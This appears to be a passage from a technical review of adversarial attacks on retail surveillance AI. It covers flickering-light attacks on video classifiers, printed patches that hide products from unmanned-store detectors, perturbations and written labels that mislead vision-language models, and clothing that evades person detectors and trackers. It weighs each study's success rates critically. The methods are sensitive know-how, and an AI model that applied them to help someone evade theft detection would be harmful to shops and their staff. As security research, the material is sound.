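A video clip gives an attacker many more inputs to change than a single frame does, and tiny changes to many inputs can add up, as they did in the toy avocado classifier. Ten greyscale frames of 80 by 60 pixels contain 48,000 numbers. I3D, a video classifier that researchers often attack, takes 90 colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 13.5 million numbers.

Someone in front of the camera can't set those numbers one by one and doesn't know where the classifier's clip begins. Suppose a classifier processes four frames at a time. It multiplies their average brightness values by +1, −1, +1 and −1 and adds the results, and a higher total makes a theft alert more likely. An attacker dims the light by 0.1 in the first frame, brightens it by 0.1 in the second, and keeps alternating, which lowers the total by 0.4. If the clip starts one frame later, the bright frames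 line up with the positive weights, so the same flicker raises the total by 0.4 and makes an alert more likely.

Over all possible starting points, the average effect of this flicker is zero. The same problem affects any linear model. Averaged over every starting point, a repeating flicker changes the score by

(sum of the frame weights) × (average change in brightness)

so only steady brightening or dimming has an effect, and the order of the frames drops out. Real video classifiers are not linear. They can respond to a change in either direction, which leaves room for a flicker that works wherever the clip begins.

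In *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019) found that changes to the video did not reach high success rates if they ignored uncertainty about where the clip starts. The researchers therefore trained a generative model to produce a pattern that would work from any starting point. They could prepare the pattern in advance and add it to footage not used to create it.

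Li and colleagues' strongest patterns caused the classifier to mislabel chosen activities more than 80% of the time, while it still labelled most other activities correctly. Such an attack would be hard to notice because the system would seem to be working. However, they added the patterns to the video data, and a shopper could not reproduce such fine changes in front of a camera. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) notes that attackers can also target the link between camera and server.

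Other attacks from those years also changed video files. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2019) made the first white-box attack on video action recognition. They concentrated their changes in a few frames and examined how the effect spread to the others. *StyleFool* (2022) used style transfer, which gives a video the colours and textures of another picture.

### Flickering light

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) carried out an attack on video classifiers in a physical room instead of by editing the video file. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, they add the same colour shift to every pixel of a frame and vary the shift from frame to frame. The attack therefore needs only three numbers per frame, for red, green and blue, or 270 for a 90-frame clip. An attacker with full control of the file could change 13.5 million. A lamp can produce roughly this kind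 of shift.

They computed the flicker in a white-box setting. In simplified form, the problem is:

minimise over δ: average of M(x + δ) + a · size(δ) + b · roughness(δ)

Here x is a clip and δ is the series of colour shifts. M measures how far the correct label leads the best wrong one. If the model gives "juggling balls" a probability of 0.60 and its next choice 0.30, the lead is 0.30. Once the wrong label leads by a set amount, M is zero, and the optimisation then works only on making the flicker less visible. Size is how strong the colour shifts are, and roughness is how abruptly they change; a and b set the balance between size and roughness. In one example, people noticed a smooth flicker less than a rough one, although its average colour shift was two and a half times as large.

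The main target was I3D, trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of about 275,000 clips showing 400 kinds of human action. The success rates below are the share of clips the model mislabelled after the attack, out of those it had labelled correctly before. The average change is a percentage of the full brightness range.

| Flicker designed for | Start of clip known | Clips mislabelled | Average change |
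|---|---|---|---|
| One particular video | Yes | 100% | 1.0% |
| One kind of action | Yes | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| Any video | Yes | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| Any video | No | 83.1% | 18.0% |

The attack was only about ten percentage points less effective when the attacker did not know when the clip started. Making it work on unfamiliar videos was harder and required a flicker roughly 15 times as strong as one made for a single video. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see this general-purpose flicker. They suggest that the attack matters mainly for systems that no person watches, or where an observer would mistake the flicker for a fault.

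The 83.1% applies to single clips, but a theft may span several clips in a row. Suppose a system raised an alert if any of five clips looked like theft, and the attack succeeded or failed on each clip independently. The attack would then fool the classifier on all five clips about 40% of the time (0.831⁵). Errors on overlapping clips tend to occur together, so the true figure could be higher.

The choice of labels also makes these results hard to apply to shops. The classifiers choose among 400 actions, many of them similar, so a small change to a clip can switch its label to a similar action. A theft detector with two labels has no such similar options, so an attack on it may need a larger change.

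Pony and colleagues also compared their optimised flicker with random flickers. With shifts limited to 20% of the brightness range, the optimised flicker fooled I3D on 93% of clips, while random flickers fooled it on 32 to 48%. On another classifier, R3D, the most disruptive type of random flicker caused errors on 58% of clips. Even with a limit of 5%, random flickers changed I3D's label on 8 to 12% of clips. A failing lamp might therefore cause some of the same errors in a shop without an attacker.

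The random flickers are also the right baseline for judging transfer. A flicker made for a model called R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of clips, but a random flicker could fool it on 58%. Across the three models compared, a flicker made for another model did between 12 and 17 percentage points better than the best random one. The models share an 18-layer design and the same training data, so this was an easy test of transfer. Pony and colleagues did not test transfer between these models and I3D, because I3D takes clips of a different size.

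For the physical test, they played the flicker through a coloured light bulb in a room while a person performed actions in front of a camera. In one version, they filmed the scene beforehand and designed the flicker for it, and in one example I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing". The wrong label appeared only after the classifier had collected 90 new frames, and it outlasted the flicker for the same reason. A second version used a general-purpose flicker that required no earlier recording. The main paper illustrates both versions with example videos but gives no physical success rate, so the percentages in the table apply only to altered files.

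The room was also much easier to control than a shop. Pony and colleagues set the light level themselves and corrected for how their camera recorded the light's colours. A shop is lit by many lamps and often daylight, which customers don't control. The experiment shows that changing the lighting can fool a video classifier through a real camera, but it is weak evidence that a shoplifter could do the same.

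### Anomaly detectors trained on videos of crime

The pose-based anomaly detectors that Yao and colleagues tested learn only from normal shopping. Weakly supervised detectors also learn from videos of crimes. Labelers mark whether a video contains a theft but not when it happens, which saves them a great deal of work.

Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), who collected UCF-Crime, trained a detector in this way. They divided each video into segments, gave every segment an anomaly score and compared videos in pairs. The main part of their loss is:

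max(0, 1 − highest score in the crime video + highest score in the normal video)

If the highest segment score is 0.7 in the crime video and 0.2 in the normal one, the loss is 0.5. Training reduces the loss by raising the first score and lowering the second. At least one segment of the crime video should show the crime, so over many pairs of videos the detector learns which segments look like crimes.

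To hide a theft from this type of detector, an attacker has to push every segment that shows the theft below the alert threshold, whereas pushing just one segment above the threshold causes a false alarm. Flooding staff with false alarms may therefore be easier than hiding a theft, although it would also draw their attention to the cameras.

In *Invisibility Cloak*, Karim and Yilmaz (2025) also hid anomalies from weakly supervised detectors, with a success rate of up to 99%, using a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the detector. That rate is a best case for an attack on video data, and it doesn't show that anything a person could wear or carry would have the same effect. The result is still evidence against the idea that training on real crimes makes a detector robust. Such training teaches the detector to separate crimes from normal activity in ordinary footage,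 not in adversarial footage.

Unlike the pose-based detectors, a weakly supervised detector that processes pixels can use the bottle and the bag as evidence, but changes in colour and light can also affect it directly.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, like the one in Yagersew's system, commonly have an image encoder that turns each frame into a list of numbers and a language model that generates text from those numbers and a written instruction. An attacker can look for a small change to the frame that makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a different scene. If this works, the language model may fluently describe something that didn't happen.

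In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) computed such changes with publicly available encoders, including CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. The altered pictures also misled larger vision-language models whose internals the attack did not use. Although this was again a test on files, it matters to a retailer that keeps its own model secret, because an attacker may be able to compute the changes on a public encoder instead.

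*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a cruder weakness with a physical object. CLIP classified a photograph of an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten label reading "iPod" on it. The model had learned to associate pictures with words so closely that writing in the scene could outweigh the object. Vision-language models have improved greatly since 2021, so the experiment identifies a type of error to test for but is little evidence of how often current models make it. Choosing a label for an apple is also much simpler than judging what a shopper did over several seconds.

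The rest of the system affects how much such errors matter. In Yagersew's design, an attacker trying to fool the vision-language model would not know which few frames it will receive. An attack that only makes the picture confusing would fail, because an "uncertain" verdict also triggers an alert. However, a more capable model does little to protect the person detector that runs before it.

Any test of such a system also has to separate misses caused by an attack from the model's ordinary mistakes. Yagersew's model missed 35 of 86 acted thefts without any attack, so an attack can only be tested on the other 51. If an attack caused 10 new misses, its success rate would be 10 out of 51, or about 20%. Counting all 45 misses as successes would give 45 out of 86, or about 52%, mostly from thefts the model already missed.

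## Printed patches in a test unmanned store

Na and colleagues tested printed patches against the kind of product recognition unmanned stores rely on. They put snacks and fruit on a mock store shelf, filmed it with a webcam and ran an object detector on the video. Patches designed to hide a product worked in 69.1% of frames for snacks and 77.6% for fruit. Patches designed to make the detector report a product that wasn't there, or mistake one product for another, worked much less often.

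### An earlier test on product photographs

Liu, Wang and colleagues had already attacked grocery recognition in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020). They targeted a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture and doesn't have to find the product first. They used RPC, a public collection of 83,739 images of 200 grocery products.

The researchers wanted a single patch that would work on any product. Because image classifiers rely heavily on texture, the researchers started from the textures of pictures that the classifier found difficult, reasoning that such pictures lie close to the border between labels. The finished patch covered less than 0.4% of the picture. In the white-box test, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 5.4%, while three earlier patch methods left accuracy between 20% and 39%. A patch optimised on half of the products cut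 accuracy to 7.2% on products left out of the optimisation.

The attack transferred unevenly to other networks. Accuracy under attack was 22% on a shallower version of the same network, 32% on an older design and 74% on a third. Liu and colleagues don't list these networks' accuracy without a patch, so the drop for each can't be calculated. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to improve transfer in a follow-up, *Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Checkout Using Perceptual and Attentional Bias*. Different networks tend to rely on the same regions of a picture, so they optimised the new patches to disrupt that shared pattern.

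Liu and colleagues also printed their patches, stuck them on four products and photographed them from several angles and distances. They tested the photographs on the image recognition systems of Taobao and JD, two Chinese shopping platforms whose models they couldn't inspect. Taobao identified all 80 photographs of the unpatched products, but only 56% of those with patches. JD's accuracy fell from 95% to 55%. In one case, Taobao labelled a carton of milk as decorations.

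They describe the platforms as a stand-in for automatic checkout, but this overstates the similarity, because a shopping platform picks from an enormous catalogue and so has many more possible wrong answers than a checkout that knows 200 products. The printed test also lacks a control. In the digital test they compared their patch with a plain white one, but they report no photographs of products with an ordinary sticker, so some of the drop may come from covering part of the packaging.

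### The shelf and the detectors

Na and colleagues moved from photographs to live video and from a classifier to object detectors. They trained the detectors on 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit, using about 1,600 pictures for each set before adding altered copies. The shelf held real snacks and realistic models of fruit.

The experiments used two detectors. YOLOv5 finds and names objects in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. On test pictures without patches, both scored above 0.99 out of 1 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and names objects. The task was easier than it would be in a supermarket, which may stock thousands of products, many in similar packaging.

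The physical trials tested only white-box attacks on YOLOv5. In each trial a patch stayed in view for 150 consecutive webcam frames, or five seconds. Na and colleagues picked five products at random from each set and varied the lighting, viewing angle and print size.

### Hiding, creating and altering

The three kinds of patch differ in how they must change the detector's presence and class scores. YOLOv5 multiplies these scores together. Suppose a packet of crisps has a presence score of 0.95 and a class score of 0.90, which multiply to about 0.86, and the cut-off for reporting a product is 0.50.

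A hiding patch only has to bring the combined score of 0.86 below the cut-off. If the class score drops to 0.50, the combined score falls to 0.48 and the packet disappears from the output. Na and colleagues found that lowering both scores together worked best in every case. When they attacked only one, the presence score was the better target on YOLOv5 and the class score was the better target on Faster R-CNN. They attribute this to the detectors' different designs, since Faster R-CNN's first stage is very good at detecting that an object is present, which makes the later classification step easier to disrupt.

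Making the detector report a product that isn't there is harder because both scores have to go up. An empty piece of shelf might have a presence score of 0.02 and a class score of 0.05 for crisps. If the patch raised only one of them to 1, the combined score would be at most 0.05. The box also has to look plausible. In the digital tests, a patch on bare background usually produced a box no larger than the patch, which a store could treat as a warning sign. A patch that overlapped a real product produced a box of about the right size.

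Altering only has to change the class score, since the real product already has a high presence score. In theory that makes it easier, but the patch covers only part of the packet. It has to outweigh the rest of the packaging, which still shows what the product is, without changing the bounding box.

These are the average success rates for printed patches, as the share of frames in which the intended error occurred:

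| Aim of the patch | Snacks | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a product | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Create a false product | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Alter one product into another | 10.1% | 10.2% |

If altering meant hiding one product and creating another, and the two steps succeeded independently, it would work about 17% of the time for snacks and 35% for fruit. The measured rates are well below that. The comparison is rough because each aim had its own patches, but it fits the idea that it is hard to make the detector report a real packet as a different product. With many altering patches, the detector stopped reporting the true product but did not report the false one.

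Na and colleagues used a printed patch of random noise as the control for the hiding patches. With the noise patch, the detector named the product correctly in all but 4 of 150 frames for a snack and all but 2 for a fruit. This is good evidence that the optimised pattern, and not just the covered packaging, caused most of the detector's failures with the hiding patches. The evidence would be stronger if they had tested the noise patch on more than one product from each set.

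Their formula counts a product as hidden whenever the detector fails to report it under its correct name. A packet of crisps that the detector boxed but labelled as biscuits would therefore count as hidden, although a customer in a store would still pay for something.

The results behind the averages for creating and altering varied widely between products. Some false products never appeared in the physical trials, while others appeared next to most of the real products tried. In the digital tests, patches created one fruit on YOLOv5 every time. The same products tended to be vulnerable on both detectors, so the cause probably lies in the products or the training pictures. A store would have to test each product, because a low average could include a few that are very easy to fake.

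Na and colleagues also tested whether it helps an attacker to know what the target product looks like, as any customer does. The patches tended to drift towards the target's colours during optimisation. Starting from those colours made the optimisation settle faster, but the finished patches were slightly less successful, at 24.3% against 25.5% or more for other starting points. The researchers then compared ten measures of colour similarity with the success of 63 altering patches. Nine of the ten correlations were negative, so more similar patches did worse. The tenth was 0.28, and the researchers built a new attack term on that measure. At the best setting they tried, the term raised success by 1.5 percentage points in one test and 4 in another. This is weak evidence that knowing the colours makes patches stronger, because one measure out of ten can easily correlate positively with success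 by chance.

### From frames to a bill

At a success rate of 69.1%, the detector still identifies the product in about 46 of the 150 frames, or a second and a half of video. How the store combines detections across frames determines whether the product ends up on the bill.

Suppose that a store looks at ten frames and that the patch succeeds or fails independently in each one. If a single sighting is enough to bill a product, the hiding patch has to work in all ten frames, which happens 0.691¹⁰, or about 2.5%, of the time. That rule has a cost, because a false product also needs only one sighting. Requiring five sightings has the opposite effect:

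| The store bills a product seen in | Hiding patch succeeds | Creating patch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 frames | 2.5% | 94% |
| At least 5 of 10 frames | 83% | 7% |

The two rules are invented, and the rates are those for snacks. Depending on the rule, the same frame-level result can mean that an attack almost never works or that it usually does.

Real frames are not independent, because the packet, the patch and the lighting hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. The detector receives almost the same picture each time and tends to make the same mistake. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example in which a tracker gives a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and then the detector misses it three times in a row. If misses were independent and happened 5% of the time, the chance that the car was still there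 would be only 11%. If misses tend to persist, it is 87.5%, because the second and third misses mostly repeat the first and so are weaker evidence that the car is gone.

Successful attacks cluster in the same way. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put patches on billboards and bus shelters in a driving simulator and tested three vision-language models. The patches worked in about 75% of frames. In clips of 8 to 12 frames, the longest run of model errors averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames. If each frame had failed independently at that rate, the longest run in a ten-frame clip would have averaged about five. The frames were half a second apart, so the longest runs lasted three seconds or more on average. Distance caused some of the clustering, since the patches worked poorly when the car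 was very near or very far away.

Differences between products have a similar effect. Suppose a patch hides half of the products in 98% of frames and the other half in 40%. The average is still 69%, but the chance of hiding a product in ten frames in a row is about 41%, nearly all of it from the first group. The 2.5% figure is therefore probably much too low. Na and colleagues report totals for each product but not the order of hits and misses, so their results are not enough to calculate the correct figure.

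The averages also rest on less data than they seem to. The 750 frames, 150 for each of five products, show only five short scenes, and a different choice of snacks could have changed the average considerably. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers often test physical patches unsystematically and that success rates over video frames don't allow a fair comparison between patches. The paper instead averages the detector's highest score in each frame. With a cut-off of 0.50, a success rate counts a product as hidden whether it scores 0.49 or 0.01, although a slight change in the light could raise the 0.49 above the cut-off.

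### Attacks without access to the model

Na and colleagues also tried two black-box attacks, both on digital pictures with YOLOv5 as the target. In the first, they optimised patches on Faster R-CNN and transferred them to YOLOv5. In the second, they assumed that an attacker could send the target many pictures and see its outputs. They trained another model to reproduce those outputs, then optimised patches on this copy.

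The table gives success rates in per cent. Na and colleagues made two versions of each patch, and the table shows the better one.

| Attack on YOLOv5 | Snacks: hide | Snacks: create | Snacks: alter | Fruit: hide | Fruit: create | Fruit: alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 33.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 39.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Transferred from Faster R-CNN | 50.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
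| Made on a copied model | 71.7 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 65.0 | 21.0 | 10.4 |
| White-box | 91.1 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 95.1 | 47.9 | 23.4 |

The noise row matters most for hiding because, in these pictures, a patch of noise already hides a third or more of the products by covering part of them. The transferred patch hides 50% of snacks, only 17 points more than noise, while the white-box patch hides 57 points more. For fruit, the gaps are 16 and 56 points. The transferred patches kept a little under a third of the white-box advantage over noise in both cases, but almost none of it for creating and altering.

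The noise patch hid the product far more often in the digital pictures than on the shelf, where it did so in under 3% of frames. The two settings evidently differ in how much of the product a patch covers, or in how easy the chosen products were to recognise. The drop from 91% in digital pictures to 69% on the shelf therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much printing and filming weakened the attack.

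Patches made by copying the model worked much better than transferred patches, and Na and colleagues conclude that repeated queries could become a substantial threat. But the two methods also used different types of detector. The transferred patches came from Faster R-CNN, while the copy was a larger version of YOLOv5, the detector under attack. The researchers did not test patches from a larger YOLOv5 trained in the ordinary way, so their comparison does not show how much the queries added.

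The queries may have added very little. Na and colleagues trained the copy on the snack and fruit pictures, using the target's answers instead of the correct labels, but the target was almost never wrong on such pictures, so its answers must have been nearly identical to the labels. The result may mostly measure transfer between two sizes of the same detector trained on the same pictures. That would still be a problem for a store that uses a well-known public design, but protecting the system from repeated queries would help little.

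Other studies support the idea that similarity between models helps attacks transfer. *AdvSerial* reports that a patch made on YOLOv5 fooled the older YOLOv2 87% of the time in tests on people, while patches made on YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN only 4 to 30% of the time. But patches can also transfer well between different designs. Those made on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, though transfer in the other direction was weaker. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares 3,540 pairings of 60 models that detect faked images. Transfer rose when two models shared a basic network or training data, and a model that resisted attacks made on one source model could still be vulnerable to those made on another. Patches made on other models might therefore fool YOLOv5 more often than the 50% that Na and colleagues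 got with patches from Faster R-CNN.

An attacker who can see the detector's confidence scores may not need a copy of it. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) kept adjusting a patch according to how the scores changed. They suppressed the main object in 77.5% of digital images on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on a transformer-based detector. They also report 89.7% on Faster R-CNN, but this is hard to reconcile with the 0.075 fall in confidence they list for that detector, because each success required a fall of at least 0.25.

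The method makes a new patch for each image and tries it repeatedly on that image. In an unmanned store, a customer's only feedback is the bill, which gives vague information once per trip, and the scene will have changed by the next trip. Someone who could query the same detector elsewhere, for instance through access sold by the supplier, would find the attack much easier.

### The limits of a test shelf

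The trials had no shoppers. When a customer lifts a product, it turns and blurs, and a hand may cover the patch. This could weaken the patch, but it also makes the product harder to recognise, so the net effect is uncertain. The noise patch would be an even more important control in trials with shoppers, because the detector would make more mistakes that the adversarial patch didn't cause.

The trials also tested only the detector's output, without a billing system, so they don't show whether hiding a product would raise or lower a customer's bill, or by how much. If a store charges for whatever disappears from the shelf, hiding a product that is still there might add it to someone's bill. If the store instead charges for what it detects in a customer's hands, hiding the product could remove it from the bill. A system that also weighs the shelf could detect that a product is gone even if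 the camera misses it.

Na and colleagues argue that even patches with low success rates can hurt a store, because occasional errors in stock, prices and promotions take up staff time and reduce customers' trust. This is plausible, especially for false products, which can cause trouble without any theft. But the researchers did not measure staff time or sales, and a store that ignored brief detections would filter out many of these errors.

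The detectors' age matters less than it may seem, because an attacker can make new patches for a newer model. YOLOv5 dates from 2020, and old patches often fail on newer models. In the *AdvSerial* tests, three newer YOLO models still found at least 92% of the people when tested against six earlier patches made for YOLOv2. But *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) found that patches optimised against YOLOv10 impaired it even after training meant to harden it.

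*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports large losses on newer models as well. Combining patches with image noise cut YOLOv8's mean average precision from 36.7 to 15.9 and YOLOv11's from 45.7 to 25.5, although the patches had not been optimised for these detectors. The noise may have caused most of the drop. On Faster R-CNN, patches alone lowered the score by about 3 points, and adding noise lowered it by another 13. The comparison includes no images with noise alone, so it can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the combination.

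The shelf test is solid evidence that a printed pattern, seen through a real camera, can make an otherwise accurate product detector miss a product far more often than a meaningless print does. It does not show whether this leads to unpaid goods. To find out, researchers would have to run whole shopping trips and compare how often a product is missing from the bill when it carries the patch and when it carries an ordinary sticker.

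## Clothing that hides people from person detectors

Clothing that fools the person detector could hide the shopper from every later stage, including pose-based theft detection, because tracking and behaviour analysis usually start from the detector's bounding box. By comparison, an adversarial patch on a packet of crisps affects one item on the bill.

Researchers have designed clothing to hide people from person detectors since 2019. In tests of real garments from 2025 and 2026, detectors missed the wearer in roughly 60 to 90% of images. None of these tests included a theft detector.

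### What a tracker does without the box

Trackers differ in how much they depend on the detector. *AdvSerial* tests adversarial clothing on four trackers, including DeepSORT and ByteTrack, which build each track from the detector's boxes. The attack on tracking succeeded 57% of the time against DeepSORT and 89% against ByteTrack, while the same measure was about 8% for people in ordinary clothes. ByteTrack was vulnerable even though it also uses low-scoring boxes that many trackers discard, because the clothing pushed the scores below even its lower cut-off.

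The attack's success rate fell to 29% against QDTrack, a tracker that also uses earlier frames. The rate for ordinary clothes was 15%, so about half of the 29% may have nothing to do with the attack.

SiamRPN++ follows a person by comparing each new frame with a stored picture of them, so it doesn't need the detector once it has started. The clothing had almost no effect on it, at 6% against 5% for ordinary clothes. In an automatic system, the first picture normally comes from the detector, so a shopper whom the detector never finds would not be tracked, but detecting them once at the entrance might be enough to keep tracking them.

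### From cardboard to cloth

In 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven printed a square patch, about 40 cm on each side, and held it in front of the body on cardboard. When they pasted the patch onto each person in test photographs, YOLOv2 found 26% of the people, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise, so most of the effect came from the pattern. For the printed patch, they showed video footage but gave no success rate.

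The KU Leuven researchers expected that a good simulation of clothing would make it possible to print a working patch on a T-shirt. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed why the simulation was needed. A patch made by the KU Leuven method and printed on a T-shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames, because cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves and the method designed the patch only for a flat surface.

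To learn how a shirt deforms, they printed a checkerboard on one, filmed people moving in it and measured where the corners of the squares went from frame to frame. They described the movement with a thin plate spline, a formula for smoothly bending a sheet. It gives the shift of a point p at position (x, y), once for the horizontal direction and once for the vertical:

shift(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ)

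The first three terms move, stretch and slant the sheet while keeping straight lines straight, and the sum adds the bending. Each rᵢ is the distance from p to one of the measured corners, cᵢ sets how strongly that corner affects the bending, and U(r) = r² log r makes the effect vary smoothly with distance. Xu and colleagues then optimised the pattern over many such deformations, just as earlier work had averaged over rotations and lighting.

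The finished T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames, compared with 37% for a version without the bending term, so modelling the folds accounts for about half of the improvement over the older patch. On Faster R-CNN, the rates were 47% with the bending term and 26% without it.

The tests used 24 phone videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial T-shirt. The shirt worked well within 4 m and when the wearer faced within about 20° of the camera. Success dropped sharply at 30°, and beyond 7 m the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The success rate also fell to 32% when the wearer sat down, because sitting covered more of the shirt. A shopper who turns towards a shelf or holds something in front of the chest would similarly make the shirt less effective.

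### Covering the whole body

A camera can't see a pattern on the chest when the wearer turns away. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) addressed this by designing AdvTexture, a repeating texture that can cover a garment of any shape, so that whatever part of the fabric faces the camera contains some of the pattern. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses with it.

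*AdvTiles* shows that adversarial patterns hide people much more often when they cover all the clothing. In digital images, a single patch of the 2019 type hid people from YOLOv5 12.6% of the time, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. Repeating the patch over all the clothing raised this to 62.1%. AdvTexture rose from 39.1% as a single patch to 96.9% when repeated. The new AdvTiles pattern reached 97.5%, so against this detector it was barely better than AdvTexture with the same coverage.

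The main advantage of AdvCaT is that it looks like ordinary camouflage. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) observed that earlier garments either worked from few angles or were very conspicuous to people. They created AdvCaT and optimised it on 3D models so that it would also work on curved, moving bodies. In the YOLOv5 comparison, AdvCaT hid 73.6% of people. AdvTiles also looks like camouflage but does about as well as the more garish designs.

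Adversarial clothing still works less well at a distance. In the digital tests of AdvTiles, the success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 m to 60.8% at 9 m. Over the same range, the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because distant people are harder to detect in any clothes. The advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. Many shop aisles are short enough for the 3 m result to matter.

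### The garments of 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Chan and colleagues tried to hide a walking person for a whole video clip (*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, 2025). Long, Jiang and colleagues made a shirt whose pattern appears only when heated (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, 2025). Zhu, Zeng and colleagues targeted systems that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one (*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, 2026). AdvTiles was designed to look natural from every side.

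| Study | Detectors | Wearers | Distance | Success with real clothes | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 and four others | Not stated | 3 m at the start | 86.2% on YOLOv3 | Frames, averaged over clips |
| Long and colleagues | YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, DETR | Not stated | Up to 30 m | Above 80% | Detected people |
| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv11 and three combined detectors | 5 | 2–15 m | 61.2–79.2% | Images, one per second |
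| *AdvTiles* | Ten, in digital tests | Not stated | 3–9 m, in digital tests | Above 90% at most angles | Images |

None of these success rates is calculated per track, so none shows how often a tracker would have lost the wearer. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because each study chooses the confidence score below which a person counts as hidden. Zhou and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3, Long and colleagues 0.5, and Zhu and colleagues 0.6. A person with a score of 0.55 would count as hidden only in the last of these three studies. The 2019 T-shirt was tested with a cut-off of 0.7, which made success even easier.

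AdvTexture's success rate in digital images depended heavily on the test. It was about 40% in the AdvSerial tests on YOLOv2, 81% in Zhou and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, and 97% in the AdvTiles tests on YOLOv5 when the pattern was repeated over the clothing.

#### Hidden for a whole clip

Zhou and colleagues optimised a shirt, trousers and a hat together on a simulated walking figure. Their training gave more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident:

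loss for the clip = Σ wₜ × scoreₜ

The weight wₜ grows exponentially with the score in frame t, so a pattern that hides the wearer in most frames but leaves a few clear detections does badly even if its average score is low.

They filmed the real clothes indoors and outdoors, from 12 directions and a height of 2.5 to 3 m. Each clip lasted about three seconds, or 180 frames. For this version of the clothing, the detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames on average, but it missed them in every frame in only 19 of 48 clips (39.6%).

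These errors cluster very strongly, because 180 misses in a row would have been practically impossible if each frame had failed independently. In the other 29 clips, the miss rate works out to about 77% on average, so the detector found the wearer in about 40 frames per clip, or about 0.7 seconds of video. Whether a tracker could use those frames depends on how close together they were.

A version that they optimised frame by frame had a frame success rate of 71.3%, about 15 points lower, but kept the wearer hidden throughout in only 2 of 48 clips, so counting frames alone can mislead. Leaving out the hat cut frame success from 86.2% to 61.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise a person.

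The study's main weakness is that it reports no results for ordinary clothes. Its digital tests showed people from above, at angles of 40° to 70°, and every rival pattern did better at 70° than at 40°, with the weakest rising from 7% to 53%. The detector may have been worse at recognising people from above whatever they wore, in which case the pattern would not account for all of the 86.2%.

#### A pattern that appears when heated

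The shirt made by Long and colleagues looks like a plain black T-shirt until heating pads inside it warm the dark dye covering its adversarial pattern. The dye turns transparent at around 30°C, and the pattern appears fully within 50 seconds. The pads also create a pattern for infrared cameras.

The claim of more than 80% success covers "diverse real-world surveillance environments", but the main paper doesn't break it down by camera, place or detector. In digital tests, success ranged from 80% to 89% on infrared images from one dataset, but only from 38% to 54% on ordinary photographs from the dataset that Thys and colleagues had used. The second range is more relevant to a shop that relies on ordinary cameras in good light.

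Long and colleagues also retested the 2019 patch on those photographs. It hid at most 35% of people from their four detectors, compared with 74% in the original test on YOLOv2. They had trained their detectors further on photographs from the same collection and limited how much of the body a patch could cover, and both changes may have lowered the rate.

Example pictures from physical tests in a lift, a room, a street and a shopping centre show the detector missing the wearer while detecting people nearby. Other pictures show the attack working at distances of up to 30 m and viewing angles within 35°. The paper doesn't give a success rate for each location, distance or angle.

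#### Two kinds of camera

Zhu and colleagues give the clearest account of a physical test. Five volunteers took part in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The researchers recorded 116 videos from all directions and sampled one pair of visible and thermal images per second, which gave 5,220 pairs. Sampling at this rate avoids counting nearly identical frames, but it can't show how long a run of misses lasted.

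YOLOv11 missed people wearing the adversarial clothing in 61.2% of ordinary images, although the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time in the digital test. The detector also missed 9.4% of people in ordinary clothes. If it would have missed the same share of the wearers anyway, the adversarial clothing hid about 57% of the people the detector would otherwise have found ((61.2 − 9.4) ÷ 90.6). Clothing with a random pattern hid people no better than ordinary clothes, which is good evidence that the optimised pattern caused the extra misses.

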